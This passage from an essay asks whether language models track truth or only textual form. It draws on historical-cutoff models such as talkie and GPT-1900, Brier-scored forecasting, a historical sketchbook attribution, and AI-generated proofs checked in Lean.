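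In the best of them, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by copying the program and changing a plus sign to a minus. The examples showed the form of a Python program but didn't include the minus sign, and no text from 1930 could have contained the answer. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. I wouldn't treat it as strong evidence, because it is only one problem and a single changed character might turn up by luck in 100 attempts.

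Researchers have also made first attempts at such a test with relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites a project called *Machina Mirabilis*, whose model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1900. The model card of a related model, mhla's *GPT-1905*, lists a training cutoff just before Einstein's papers of 1905. Its training text covers Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work, but not special relativity or the photon.

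If models of this size fail to discover new physics, we learn little about whether text can lead to it, because models this weak at school science won't discover relativity however good their training text is. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-1900 scored 23.9% on the harder half of a set of school science questions, about what it would get by guessing. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%.

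Success would also be hard to interpret because most of these models were trained with help from modern ones. GPT-1900's developer used text written freely by modern models to teach it to answer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored talkie's answers during post-training, and a final round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues admit that this shapes the model anachronistically. An earlier version wrote in bulleted lists after this process. In Luo and colleagues' recall test, post-training raised talkie's stricter score from 2.9% to 34.5%. Most of that gain probably came from learning how to answer a question, but nobody has ruled out that some of it came from Claude. A judge model trained on texts about relativity could also reward partial steps towards the theory, and so lead another model to it even if that model's pretraining data contained no modern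 documents.

The prompt can also reveal the answer. A tester who shows the model two or three puzzling experiments has chosen them from thousands, knowing which ones turned out to matter, whereas Einstein had to make that selection himself. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws instead. These laws can't leak, since no text describes them, but such worlds test whether a model can find laws from data, not whether it learned anything true from reading.

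Tests on larger historical models would settle more. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest historical models. But larger models would also recall more of their training text, including any later text that has leaked into it.

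### Forecasts

Talkie's predictions read like a 1930 newspaper. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie described 2026 as a world of railroads and steamships and predicted that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." Its output then included a warning about smouldering animosities, with China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. But the model also has some details of the Second World War from leaked text, so an answer in a period voice doesn't prove that it contains only information from the period.

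The answer that war was unlikely, but that a spark might set it off at any moment, is also impossible to mark because its hedges would have fitted either outcome. Hedges may not reflect a model's uncertainty either. The classical Chinese model of Chen and colleagues used phrases such as "this foolish minister does not know" more often when answering familiar kinds of question (8.3% of answers) than unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Officials in the old texts used the phrase out of politeness, often before giving a detailed answer. The difference is only suggestive because it comes from successive copies of one model.

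Forecasters avoid the problem by asking for a probability f and scoring it against what happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's real chance is q, the expected score is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, so the best policy is to make f equal to q. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, one of 50% scores 0.25 and one of 90% scores 0.57. Tone, citations and careful qualifications don't affect the score. Since a forecast of 90% can be as well written as one of 30%, forecasting skill is hard to explain as a command of form.

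Consensus is harder to exclude. A model can do well by predicting that startling things won't happen, or by copying the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. The useful comparison is therefore with the market or the crowd on the same questions on the same day. Suppose a market gives each of ten events a 70% chance, and seven happen. It scores 0.21. A model that gave 90% to those seven and 30% to the other three would score 0.034, and it couldn't have got there from the market's prices, which were all the same. (With only ten events, it might have been lucky.)

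In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions that are still open when forecasters answer them. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, far better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so GPT-4.5's score is best read as a minimum for what models can do.

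Financial markets provide another test, because prices already reflect much of what investors believe. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on web text sorted by date, saving a copy for each month from 2013 to 2024. They used these models to turn text into lists of numbers, then used the numbers to choose investments. The portfolios earned positive returns after adjusting for risk and did nearly as well as portfolios from models that had seen later text, so hindsight explains little of the profit. But part of the profit comes from the method that turns the numbers into investments, and a portfolio can also earn money by taking risks that the usual measures miss.

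### A sketchbook and a diary

A claim about the past can work like a forecast if the model hasn't encountered the evidence that settles it. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) presents such a case. Humphries, a historian, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who drew an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, held at Yale University, that records a journey from Montreal to Fort William and back.

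According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*, the model searched public sources and named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, a French aristocrat who had spent most of 1808 in Canada as a British officer. It added that a microfilm of his diary at Cleveland State University would help settle the question. The diary had matching handwriting and notes about making sketches on that journey.

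The sketchbook's artist was unknown, so the model had no consensus to repeat, and the suggestions Humphries made in the prompt were false leads. A model that had learned only how historians argue could have produced a plausible name, but the diary would have confirmed it only by great luck. Still, this is one published success, and its weight depends on how many other mysteries the model got wrong. A handwriting match judged by two people is also less certain than a calculation.

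### New proofs

Mathematics has changed fastest. On 24 November 2026, Humphries counted hundreds of hard problems that language models had solved within about two months. He included Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which he says was solved in September. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model said to have solved Navier–Stokes.

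Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A model trained on a great many papers can reproduce their form, such as putting a lemma before a theorem or writing "it follows easily" in place of a page of work, even when the argument has a gap. A referee therefore still needs to check any manuscript without a formal proof.

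A Lean proof leaves much less room for error, and the checker can list every axiom that the proof uses. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem, because the checker would also accept a proof of a subtly different statement.

Humphries reports two further results from Anthropic. In November, its researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Humphries says the proof can be verified in Lean but human experts don't yet understand it. A few days after the announcement, Anthropic posted a solution to the VP versus VNP problem, the question of whether certain polynomials are too hard to compute efficiently. Humphries wrote a day after that and mentions no outside check of the solution.

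If the Riemann proof stands, it separates truth unusually well from what people already believe and from what persuades them. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a model could have learned from them to call it true, but it couldn't have learned a proof because they had none. Experts can't yet follow the proof, so it didn't pass by persuading them.

### Model, search and verifier

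A proof checker can also make a poor model look good. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs of a theorem, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being valid, and publishes whichever one the checker accepts. It will succeed about 63% of the time. The published proof is valid, but the model was wrong in nearly all its attempts and may have been equally confident in each. In such a case the system as a whole tracks truth because the checker separates valid proofs from invalid ones.

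But the checker can't find a proof by itself. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols, and no computer could find a valid proof by searching them at random. Even a model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would do far better than random search. Such a model must have learned something about which steps lead towards a proof, and if no one had solved the problem before, it can't have copied the whole proof.

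A finished proof doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the model, which depends on how many attempts failed, whether the checker's error messages guided the later ones, and what people contributed by choosing the problem or suggesting a method. The last question applies directly to the Riemann proof, because Alpöge is a mathematician as well as an Anthropic researcher. Testers could learn more by having a model rank its own attempts before the checker runs. If the valid proofs ranked near the top on problems with no published solution, the model would be telling valid proofs from invalid ones without the checker's help.
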